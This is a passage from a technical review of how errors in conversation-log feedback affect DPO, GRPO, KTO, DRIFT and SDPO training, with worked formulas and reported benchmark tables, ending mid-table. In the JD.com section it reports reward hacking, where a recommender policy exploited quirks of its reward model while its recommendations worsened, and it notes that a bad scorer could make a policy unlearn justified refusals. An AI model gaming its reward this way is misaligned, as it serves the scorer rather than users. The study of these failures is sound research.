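The flip rate of a log is unknown, and estimates vary widely. Liu and colleagues' two comparisons give 42% and 75% for before-and-after pairs from LMSYS. At 42%, robust DPO would need about 39 times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. Overestimating the rate is also risky. If a developer assumes 20% and the true rate is 10%, the expected loss becomes $1.17\,\ell(m)-0.17\,\ell(-m)$, which falls without limit as the margin $m$ grows. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, but held-out labels from the same log contain the same errors. Paying annotators to check a few hundred mined pairs would give a better estimate.

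Even an accurate average rate of wrong labels would not describe errors that favour one kind of response. Luo and colleagues simulated such systematic flips and gave every method clean validation labels for tuning. RW-DPO still reduced the average error in the learned direction only from 34 degrees with plain DPO to 32. At a 40% flip rate, both methods were off by about 58 degrees.

Methods that rely on the policy's preferences are particularly weak here because the policy learned those preferences from the same labels. Among the refusal pairs, RW-DPO would give less weight to the few correct ones. If the policy has learned to recognise GPT-4's style in WildFeedback's chosen responses, its preferences will match nearly every label, including those based on a misread message, so the method would have little disagreement to detect.

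None of the experiments described here trained a model on conversations between users and a deployed chatbot. Most flipped labels in UltraFeedback, HH or similar curated datasets. Kim and colleagues' second test used records from a maternal health programme, but a language model supplied the preferences. Yang and colleagues' main test used the dataset closest to a log, Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels are inferred from Reddit users' votes on comments. They treated those labels as correct and added the errors themselves.

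## What happens when log feedback drives GRPO?

The corrected DPO losses all use existing preference pairs. GRPO instead needs several scored responses to the same prompt, but a log entry normally contains only one response and one reaction.

In a group of one, the average reward is the response's own reward, so the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Pooling logged responses to different prompts would make a larger group, but a shared average would favour the kinds of reply users copy most, for example factual answers over chat.

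The usual solution is to take only the prompt from the log, sample a new group of responses, and have a reward model score them in place of users. A developer can train that reward model on the reactions in the log. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) takes a similar approach. It samples several responses to each conversation context from real logs, scores them with a reward function built from the same logs, and trains with GRPO. A company with live users can also collect reactions to the current policy's responses, as Cursor does in its code editor, but a user rarely reacts to several responses to the same request.

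Using a scorer changes how labelling errors reach the policy. A misread message produces one wrong pair in DPO, but in GRPO it affects the policy only through the scorer. Thousands of correct labels may outweigh the error, or the scorer may generalise from it. If the scorer learns to favour tables, it will do so in every group that contains one, throughout training.

### A group of two is a pair

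Suppose a group contains only two responses, with different rewards. The mean lies halfway between the rewards, and the standard deviation is half the gap, which is also each reward's distance from the mean. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, whatever the two rewards were. If the rewards are equal, both advantages are 0. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and any adjustment for length, the update follows $g^+-g^-$, where $g^+$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the higher-scoring response and $g^-$ that of the lower-scoring one. This is the bracketed difference in the DPO gradient. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, conclude that GRPO is in effect a version of DPO that generates and labels its own pairs during training. The link extends to larger groups. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that when every reward is 0 or 1, GRPO's objective is a sum over all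 the pairs that match a rewarded response with an unrewarded one.

The two methods still respond differently to a wrong label. DPO's factor $\sigma(-m)$ gives flipped pairs extra weight. Two-response GRPO has no such factor, so it gives wrongly and correctly ranked pairs equal weight. If the scorer reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, regardless of their content, the average update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times what a perfect scorer would give. With a scorer that is right 70% of the time, the average update therefore has the correct direction but 40% of the size. The policy is also less likely to memorise individual labels, because it keeps generating new responses.

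Wu and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems with groups of two and groups of sixteen responses. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average benchmark score achieved with groups of sixteen, while using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. Some individual results fell further. One 1.5-billion-parameter model had a 46.8% chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of two, compared with 56.4% with groups of sixteen.

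These experiments used automatic checks that mark an answer right or wrong, and Wu and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work. A reward model trained on a log normally returns continuous scores, which almost never tie. Two letters to the landlord that score 2.50 and 2.51 would get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a useless letter and an excellent one. If the 0.01 difference is noise, the policy gets a full-sized update in a random direction.

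In groups of more than two responses, the weight GRPO puts on a pair depends on the other responses. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO in general for this reason. For example, if a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their advantages differ by 2. If two responses that score 0 are added, the original pair's advantages become 1.41 and 0.47, a difference of 0.94.

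### What normalisation does to a wrong score

Suppose the policy writes eight equally good responses, and the scorer mistakenly gives one of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the rewarded response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of rewarded responses. It also shows a rewarded response's advantage under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

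| Rewarded responses out of eight | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not rewarded | Advantage if rewarded, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 |

Normalisation thus gives the largest update to a response whose reward differs from the rest of its group. That is useful when one attempt in eight solves a hard problem, but a single response rewarded by mistake gets an equally large update. In the last row, the scorer wrongly withholds a reward from one of eight good responses, and the policy moves sharply away from that response.

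The amplification grows with group size. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone rewarded response in a group of $G$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.87 for sixteen responses. GRPO's clipping rule hardly helps, because it limits how far the policy moves, not the size of the advantage. At the first update after sampling, the policy has not moved yet, so the full 3.87 goes into the gradient.

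Lone mistakes are common when the policy is weak. Suppose all its responses to a prompt are bad, and the scorer wrongly rewards 5% of them. About 34% of groups of eight will then contain at least one spurious reward, and most of those will contain exactly one. The other 66% have identical rewards and produce no update, so everything the policy learns from this prompt comes from the scorer's mistakes.

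Random scoring errors largely cancel out over many groups, though they make training less stable. But if the scorer gives tables higher scores, the only response with a table in its group gets an advantage of +2.65 every time, and the policy learns to write tables.

For continuous scores, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, estimate how often the update goes the right way. They consider a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from its group's average and assume that the scorer's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The probability that its advantage has the correct sign is

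$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the spread of true quality within the group divided by the typical size of the scorer's error. In a group of eight, the probability is 98% when the spread is twice the error, 86% when they are equal, and 70% when the spread is half the error. Making the group larger does not improve these odds. They probably worsen during training, because a policy that has settled into a style writes eight similar responses, while normalisation keeps the advantages as large as before.

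The errors can come from wording alone. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba rewrote each of 60 group-travel plans in 55 ways that left the itinerary unchanged, then had three language models score them. For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, rewording produced 2.6 times as much variance in the scores as rescoring the same text did. The judges were general models not trained on logs, but a reward model trained on users' reactions to wording could have the same weakness.

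### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a simple rule for rewards of 0 and 1. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad responses that get a 1, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of good responses that get a 0. A good response earns on average $1-\text{FNR}$ and a bad one earns FPR. The difference is

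$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$$

Subtracting the group's average does not change this difference, and normalisation divides it by the standard deviation. In a large group, the expected gap between the advantages of good and bad responses is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{good}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{bad}]=\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\qquad q=(1-\text{FNR})-Jp$$

where $p$ is the share of the policy's responses that are bad and $q$ is the share that get a reward.

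Suppose a scorer rewarded 30% of satisfying replies and no others, matching the rates at which users copied replies in the earlier invented log. Its false-negative rate would be 70%, its false-positive rate 0%, and $J$ would be 0.3. With $p=0.4$, $q$ is 0.18, $\sigma$ is 0.38 and the gap is 0.78. A perfect scorer would give a gap of 2.04, so 38% of the signal remains.

A well-trained reward model could do better than this, because it can score each reply by its probability of being copied instead of by a random outcome. If it predicted a 30% chance of copying for every satisfying reply and 0% for every other, normalisation would produce the same advantages as a perfect scorer. Errors that depend on a reply's content would not average out in this way.

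The same error rates weaken the training signal more when a prompt is very hard or very easy for the policy. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses falls by half, from 2.00 to 1.01, on a prompt that the policy answers well 50% of the time. On a prompt that it answers well 10% of the time, the gap falls by about two thirds, from 3.33 to 1.15.

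If bad responses earn rewards more often than good ones, $J$ is negative. Good responses then get below-average advantages, and each update makes them rarer. Rad and colleagues treat training as a continuous process with learning rate $\eta$, in which the share of bad responses changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Under GRPO, bad responses eventually disappear if $J$ is positive, however small, and take over if it is negative. Noise that leaves $J$ positive only delays their disappearance. DPO is more moderate in both cases. For example, if 55% of the labels on a set of similar pairs are flipped at random, DPO's margin settles at −0.20, a mild preference for the worse response, whereas GRPO without a KL penalty does not settle at an intermediate preference.

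Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the results of automatic checks on Python problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 problems for two epochs, with groups of eight sampled answers per problem and no KL penalty, and averaged the results over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Solved at first attempt |
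|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

A scorer only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Part of that collapse may be a side effect of the length limit, since responses that exceeded it scored zero even if they would have reached a correct answer. The runs with positive $J$ improved but did not catch up with clean training in two epochs, so the claim that they eventually would rests on the theory.

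The formula also explains the two rows with $J=0.3$. Early in training, most responses are bad, so false positives are spread over many of them and raise the standard deviation. At a success rate of 12.8%, the large-group gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, many of which receive no reward, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60. False negatives (missed praise), which are very common in logs, are therefore less harmful here than false positives (undeserved praise).

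GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so its update on each kind of prompt depends on $J$ for that kind. Log feedback with a good average $J$ can therefore still train the policy in the wrong direction on some kinds of prompt. Peng and colleagues' uncorrected reward model chose the right response in only 28.5% of test pairs where the language model should have refused. If it did equally badly on pairs sampled from the policy, the average update in two-response GRPO would go in the wrong direction, at 43% of the strength of the correct one. The policy would unlearn justified refusals while improving on other prompts.

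### Correcting the rewards

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the idea behind robust DPO to rewards. If the scorer returns $\tilde r$, which is 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}$$

If the log records 20% of bad responses as 1 and 30% of good responses as 0, the correction turns a recorded 1 into 1.6 and a recorded 0 into −0.4. The average reward is then $0.7\times1.6-0.3\times0.4=1$ for a good response and $0.2\times1.6-0.8\times0.4=0$ for a bad one, the same as with a perfect scorer.

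On its own, this does nothing for GRPO. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and normalisation undoes any shift or rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without errors. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the errors contribute:

$$Z=\widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})+(1-\bar r)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{J^2}$$

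where $\bar r$ is the average corrected reward. When half of the responses are good, the example gives $0.99-0.74=0.25$, which is the variance of clean rewards. Dividing by $\sqrt Z=0.5$ gives advantages of +2.2 and −1.8, compared with +1.11 and −0.90 before correction.

All the advantages in the group have roughly doubled, and none has changed sign. The correction restores the signal's strength but does not identify which rewards were wrong. In Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by $\sqrt Z$, the correction divides every advantage by the same number if all prompts share one pair of error rates. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate and lowering the KL penalty, which a developer could do without knowing the error rates.

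The KL penalty also explains why El Mansouri and colleagues appear to contradict Rad and colleagues. El Mansouri and colleagues include the penalty in their analysis and prove that noisy rewards lead to a permanently worse policy. Noise weakens the reward signal while the penalty's strength stays fixed, so the policy stops closer to the reference. Rad and colleagues find the same when they add a penalty to their model. The penalty also prevents the policy from converging entirely on bad responses when $J$ is negative.

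The method assumes that every response is either right or wrong, that the chance of a reward error depends only on which of the two it is, and that $J$ is positive. It also needs the error rates for right and wrong responses. To estimate them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data, corrupted half of the correct answers, and counted the reward model's mistakes. Conversation logs have no reference answers, so a developer would have to pay annotators to judge a sample.

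On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction recovered part of the performance lost to artificial errors in the rewards. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.2% without the correction and 68.3% with it, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. At lower error rates, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored up to 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% for clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. In these Dr. GRPO runs, the correction is equivalent to changing two training settings, so the original settings may simply have been too cautious for the Llama model.

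They also tested the natural errors of existing reward models, though still on problems with known answers. A reward model with 2% false positives and 39% false negatives gave the largest gain, raising the Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of bad solutions, the Qwen model gained 1.5 points and the Llama model gained 0.1.

Those figures are for Dr. GRPO. In the two tests of standard GRPO with real reward models, the full correction added 2.7 and 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues' argument implies that correcting the rewards without changing the divisor should have no effect, but doing so lowered the score by 3.7 points in one test and raised it by 0.8 in the other. If the runs differed in no other way, chance variation could account for the full correction's gains.

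### Clicks as a reward at JD.com

The closest test of GRPO on real log feedback comes from online shopping. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, trained a language model at the Chinese retailer JD.com to recommend products. The model received a customer's history as its prompt and responded with a short code for the next product. The reward model was part of the shop's existing ranking system, trained on logged clicks and purchases. It ranked a randomly chosen clicked product above an unclicked one about 76% of the time, but was less reliable for products that customers had rarely been shown.

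Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 175,000 interaction sequences from one week. They kept the set small partly because ordinary GRPO on more data led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploited quirks of the reward model while its recommendations got worse.

They first checked whether the reward model had any information that the policy lacked. The policy proposed 50 products for each customer, and they compared how the two models ranked the product the customer later chose. Its average position was almost the same in both rankings, 15.8 for the policy and 15.3 for the reward model. In the 42% of cases where the policy had ranked the right product outside its top third, the reward model moved it up from an average position of 30.1 to 18.7. Some of that gain is automatic, since even a random ordering would put the product at about 25, but the rest suggests that the reward model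 helps when the policy is uncertain.

Their method, AdaGRPO, always trains the policy to imitate the customer's real choice. It adds the GRPO loss only for cases that pass two tests:

- The policy ranks the real choice outside the top third of its own candidates, so imitation alone has not yet taught it the answer.
- The reward model ranks the real choice in the top third and puts five products generated for other customers in the bottom tenth.

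Only about 12% of cases met both conditions in the preliminary analysis. The table shows the results at the end of training. The hit rate is how often the top ten recommendations included the real choice, and an invalid code is one that matches no product.

| Training | Hit rate | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the starting model) | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| GRPO only | 10.39% | 0.89% |
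| Fixed mixture of GRPO and imitation | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the reward model's average score for the top ten from 0.198 to 0.216 but lowered the hit rate. The fixed mixture raised the score further, to 0.239, and left the hit rate almost unchanged. AdaGRPO's advantage over the fixed mixture is less certain than it appears from the table. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also split the test cases into five equal groups by difficulty. The average hit rate across these groups is 10.66% for the fixed mixture and 10.71% for AdaGRPO, a difference of 0.05 points, compared with 0.57 points in the overall figures.

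They then tested the fixed mixture and AdaGRPO on live customers, comparing each with the production system at the time. The fixed mixture ran from 1 to 15 March. It had produced a large gain in the reward model's score, but its changes in effective product-page views (+0.09%) and time spent (+0.01%) were not statistically significant. AdaGRPO ran from 24 to 31 March and raised page views by 0.43% and time spent by 0.23%, both statistically significant.

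Xu, Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly, because the tests ran at different times against different controls. Changes in the products on sale or the production system could explain some of the difference. Also, one significant result and one insignificant result do not establish that the two methods differ. Nobody tested GRPO without imitation on customers.

AdaGRPO relies on the customer's next choice, which shopping logs record and which serves as a right answer. A developer can therefore check the reward model on each case before trusting it. Chat logs mostly lack such an answer. For example, a user who complains about a formal letter doesn't supply a finished alternative. An edited reply would come closer, so the developer of a writing assistant that records edits could run a similar test.

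## How well do models trained on logs without a reward model do?

Chat logs rarely contain a right answer to check a reward model against, so some researchers leave the reward model out and train on what users wrote. Their experiments use real conversations, mostly from WildChat, so the data contains the natural errors of a log rather than artificially flipped labels.

### Mined pairs against UltraFeedback

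Shi and colleagues compared WildFeedback with UltraFeedback as training data. They trained small instruction-tuned versions of Phi 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 for one epoch each to imitate the chosen responses, then for one epoch each with DPO.

Training used the whole GPT-4 version of WildFeedback. The on-policy version avoids a reward model, but a GPT-4 judge filtered out pairs whose chosen response didn't fit the user's preferences.

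UltraFeedback's original responses came from outdated models, so new ones were generated. For a GPT-4 version, GPT-4 wrote two responses to each of 20,000 prompts and picked the better one. For an on-policy version, the model being trained wrote five responses, GPT-4 picked the best, and one of the other four was randomly chosen as the rejected response. The table averages the scores of the three models.

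| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 25.3% | 20.3% | 7.32 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 version | 36.2% | 31.1% | 7.64 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 version | 35.1% | 30.2% | 7.61 |
| WildFeedback, on-policy version | 33.9% | 29.4% | 7.53 |
| UltraFeedback, on-policy version | 31.4% | 26.0% | 7.39 |

Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical questions, and MT-Bench scores answers to 80 two-turn questions out of ten. GPT-4 models judge all three benchmarks.

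WildFeedback beat UltraFeedback in 11 of 12 comparisons between the on-policy versions, counting the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate as the fourth measure, but in only 8 of 12 with GPT-4's responses. Shi and colleagues' claim that WildFeedback consistently wins is therefore nearly true only of the on-policy versions. Training on either dataset raised the average AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores by about 6 to 11 points, and the difference between the datasets was never more than 3.4 points.

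Much of the gain from the GPT-4 version may come from distillation, in which a weaker model improves by learning from a stronger model's text. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* raises this objection to WildChat and WildFeedback in general, because their responses come from other models, which makes it hard to tell what the user feedback contributed.

The on-policy comparison is fairer in this respect, but the two datasets have very different prompts. WildFeedback's on-policy prompts average about 1,000 tokens and often include several earlier turns, whereas UltraFeedback's average 159. The study did not include a model trained on WildChat conversations in which the user did not complain, which would have separated the effect of the prompts from that of the feedback.

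### Judging with a checklist

General benchmarks don't measure whether a model gives users what they asked for in their complaints, so Shi and colleagues built a test from conversations and users kept out of training. GPT-4 compares two answers to the same conversation, using a checklist of preferences the real user expressed later, and picks the better one. To avoid testing one person's quirks, the researchers sorted the prompts into 70 clusters and took the ten with the most typical preferences from each. After they removed duplicates and nonsensical tasks, 540 prompts remained.

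Without the checklist, Llama 3 trained on the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback won 45.5% of comparisons with Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback and lost 38.8%. With the checklist, it won 50.8%.

Six annotators judged 200 conversations in the same way. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 57.14% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 63.27% of the time. The kappas are 0.37 and 0.44, which imply that guessers would agree about a third of the time. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but people often disagreed about which answer was better even when they had the user's wishes in writing.

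The checklist also favours WildFeedback, because GPT-4 compiled the checklists in the same way as the preference lists that guided the chosen responses in training. A higher score shows that the model learned the preferences GPT-4 extracts from complaints, which may differ from what the users would have liked.

### Marking each reply good or bad

A developer can skip GPT-4's rewrites and train on the logged replies themselves. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, suits this because it trains on single responses marked good or bad. It compares how much more likely a response has become since training began with the policy's average drift from the reference, $z$:

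$$u=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z\right]$$

Leaving aside the weights that balance the two classes, KTO's loss is $1-\sigma(u)$ for a good response and $1-\sigma(-u)$ for a bad one. The update's strength is proportional to $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.25 when $u$ is 0 and only 0.02 when $u$ is 4 or −4. KTO therefore nearly ignores a label that strongly conflicts with the policy, whereas DPO gives it almost full weight. This should limit the harm from random errors.

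Liu and colleagues used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on replies that had drawn praise or complaints. They also trained the models to imitate new responses from GPT-4o-mini, using 20,000 conversations per run. Some of these responses answered randomly chosen requests, some answered requests whose original reply had drawn a complaint, and some rewrote the original reply, taking the complaint into account.

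They tested the results on MT-Bench and on 500 questions from WildBench, a set of difficult requests from the same source as WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| **LMSYS data** | | | | |
| KTO on logged replies | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| Fresh answers, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
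| Fresh answers, after complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| Rewrites using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| **WildChat data** | | | | |
| KTO on logged replies | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers, after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.33 with LMSYS data and to 24.29 with WildChat data. The smaller drop could be chance, since repeated imitation runs on Vicuna varied by between 1.2 and 3.4 points, though the study reports no spread for KTO itself. Mistral gained a great deal from the WildChat data and little from LMSYS. It started from such a low score that the ordinary ChatGPT replies in WildChat were probably good examples for it, while LMSYS contains weaker replies and many users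 praising jailbroken ones.

KTO's resistance to random errors doesn't help with that kind of praise. A complaint is also of limited use to KTO, because training on it makes the old reply less likely without indicating what should replace it.

The fresh answers improved every score, but whether users had complained about the original reply made little difference. On MT-Bench, requests that had led to complaints were better training material for Vicuna but worse for Mistral. On WildBench, they were never better and were significantly worse in one of the four comparisons. Most of the benefit evidently came from GPT-4o-mini.

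Training on rewrites that used the content of the complaint gave the best MT-Bench score in three of four cases, but the worst WildBench score of the three kinds of imitation in all four. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench after this training than before it. Liu and colleagues checked the ranking for Vicuna and the WildChat data with WildBench's own judging prompt, and the rewrites again came last.

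They offer two explanations. Fixing particular failures may help with MT-Bench's easier questions but not with harder ones. Alternatively, a model trained on rewrites may learn to guess what the user wants but hasn't said, and so follow clear instructions less closely. WildBench questions average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, so they leave less to guess.

The second explanation fits the problem of hidden information in mined pairs. On the WildChat data, the reward model scored the rewrites above fresh answers 44% of the time when given the complaint and 9% of the time without it. A policy that has learned to write two-line notes to landlords might do well on a vague request for a message but badly on a page of instructions for a formal one.

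### Using the complaint as a rejected response

The imitation runs never used the reply that had drawn the complaint. DRIFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, makes it the rejected response. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Collect the prompts and replies from the log where the user expressed dissatisfaction.
2. Have the current policy write a new response to each prompt, and mark it as chosen.
3. Train with DPO for one epoch, keeping the logged reply as the rejected response.
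4. Return to step 2 with the updated policy.

The published algorithm gives the policy only the original prompt in step 2, but the experiments on WildFeedback also gave it the complaint and an instruction to improve. Neither version checks whether the new response is better.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model had a warm start of three epochs of DPO on the 491 before-and-after pairs in which the user became satisfied. The experiments then compared DRIFT with SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) and iterative DPO. SPIN reverses DRIFT's arrangement, using a logged reply that satisfied the user as the chosen response and a new sample from the policy as the rejected one. In iterative DPO, the policy generates both responses. The table gives the scores after two rounds. Its WildBench scale differs from the one in the previous table.

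| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Warm start only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| SPIN, about 4,000 pairs | 37.9 | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Iterative DPO, about 4,000 pairs | 48.9 | 56.6 | 40.1 | 47.3 |
| Iterative DPO, about 11,000 pairs | 46.2 | 51.4 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 pairs | 51.1 | 57.6 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
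| DRIFT, about 11,000 pairs | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7 | 44.9 |

DRIFT had the best WildBench scores at both model sizes, but its length-corrected AlpacaEval scores were less favourable. Iterative DPO beat DRIFT by almost four points on AlpacaEval with the 14-billion-parameter model and 4,000 pairs, although Wang and colleagues write that DRIFT wins on every measure. Training on the 491 warm-start pairs alone produced most of DRIFT's AlpacaEval gain on the smaller model, and the later rounds lowered the larger model's score.

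Iterative DPO did not use a reward model on log data. The policy wrote the chosen response given the complaint and an instruction to improve, and the rejected response given neither. At one point the paper attributes iterative DPO's results to guidance from a reward model, but by its description only the UltraFeedback runs used one. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether filtering mined pairs would help, whereas Jin and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered runs do.

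Comparing DRIFT with iterative DPO isolates the effect of the rejected response, since both methods write the chosen one in the same way. In iterative DPO, the complaint and the instruction are the only systematic difference between the two responses, so the policy learns to behave as if it had read a complaint that isn't in the prompt. More data of this kind made both models worse. In DRIFT, the rejected response also comes from an older ChatGPT model, so the two responses differ in general quality as well.

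That quality gap may matter more than the complaint. Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a curated dataset with no users, using the response GPT-4 rated lower as the rejected one. The larger model scored 59.3 on WildBench, a point higher than with the log. The smaller one scored 50.3, slightly lower than with the log but still above its starting point. Running DRIFT on WildChat replies that nobody complained about would help test this. If it did just as well, the method would mainly be a way to learn from the difference between a new model and an old one.

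### Does the margin survive?

Wang and colleagues also argue that DRIFT keeps learning after SPIN has stalled. SPIN trains the policy to imitate a fixed set of chosen responses. Eventually the chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution, so the preference labels become arbitrary and the updates cancel on average. In DRIFT, the rejected response is a real failure that the policy moves away from, so the difference between chosen and rejected responses should persist.

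Their lemma makes this precise. Let $d$ be the bracketed difference of gradients in the DPO formula. If at least a share $p_0$ of the pairs have $\sigma(-m)\ge\tau$, and $d$ has an average length of at least $\Delta$ among those pairs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\|\;\ge\;\beta\,\tau\,p_0\,\Delta$$

For example, if half of the pairs have a margin below 2 and beta is 0.1, the average gradient has a length of at least $0.1\times0.12\times0.5\times\Delta=0.006\,\Delta$. The lemma assumes that enough pairs keep a modest margin, and doesn't show that DRIFT's pairs will.

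The lemma also concerns the average size of the individual gradients, whereas the result about SPIN concerns the size of the average gradient. Large individual gradients can cancel, which is what happens when SPIN stalls. SPIN's pairs can therefore satisfy the lemma too, so the lemma does not distinguish the two methods.

According to a further theorem, a small enough training step raises the policy's expected quality if the chosen response is truly better in some share of the pairs and the updates from those pairs improve the policy on average. However, the proof leaves out all the other pairs, which is valid only if they do no harm on balance. In a log, those pairs include the misread messages and unfair complaints, so the theorem gives little assurance against the errors that matter most here.

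The experiments more directly support the idea that DRIFT avoids settling into one narrow style. The researchers sampled 128 responses to each of 50 prompts from each trained model, mapped them by meaning, and marked the regions where highly rated responses were concentrated. At both model sizes, DRIFT's responses covered more of those regions than SPIN's or iterative DPO's.

### Comparing a model with itself in hindsight

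Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with pairs and labels as well as the reward model. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), relies on the model's ability to understand a complaint when it reads one. The model scores a reply twice, once with the original prompt and once with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint. The advantage of token $i$ is

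$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability given the original prompt and the part of the reply before it, and $q_i$ is its probability when the prompt also contains the user's next message. Training raises the probability of tokens that look better in hindsight and lowers that of tokens that look worse. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but SDPO can penalise one phrase and keep the rest.

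In one of their examples, a user who has received a draft email asks for it in a formal, professional tone. Words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" then get large negative advantages. To illustrate with invented numbers, if "Hey" had a probability of 20% without the request in the model's context and 2% with it, its advantage would be $\ln(0.02/0.20)=-2.3$.

In another example, the user asks for a friendly status email and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The advantages are close to zero throughout, so the change of subject has almost no effect. This is encouraging because changes of subject misled the GPT-based detectors in Saito and colleagues' tests. But the evidence consists of 24 illustrations, half with relevant follow-ups and half with unrelated ones, and doesn't include an error rate.

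Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect that SDPO serves users. They assume that users favour follow-up messages with a higher reward, and that the model updates on a message as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would. The average log-ratio for a whole response is then

$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

which they read as the user's hidden reward plus a normalising term. In DPO, the term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here $Z$ depends on the response too, and it can undo the effect of the reward. If a response lowers the reward of every possible follow-up by the same amount, $r$ and $\log Z$ fall equally and the advantage doesn't change. The formula therefore doesn't establish that SDPO favours the responses users like most.

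### Results on 14,000 conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on the roughly 14,000 WildFeedback conversations in which the user wrote a follow-up, which gave about 50,000 sets of a prompt, a reply and the user's next message. Older ChatGPT models had written the replies, so this training only approximates SDPO on replies from the model being trained. The table shows each model's scores before and after training.

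| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
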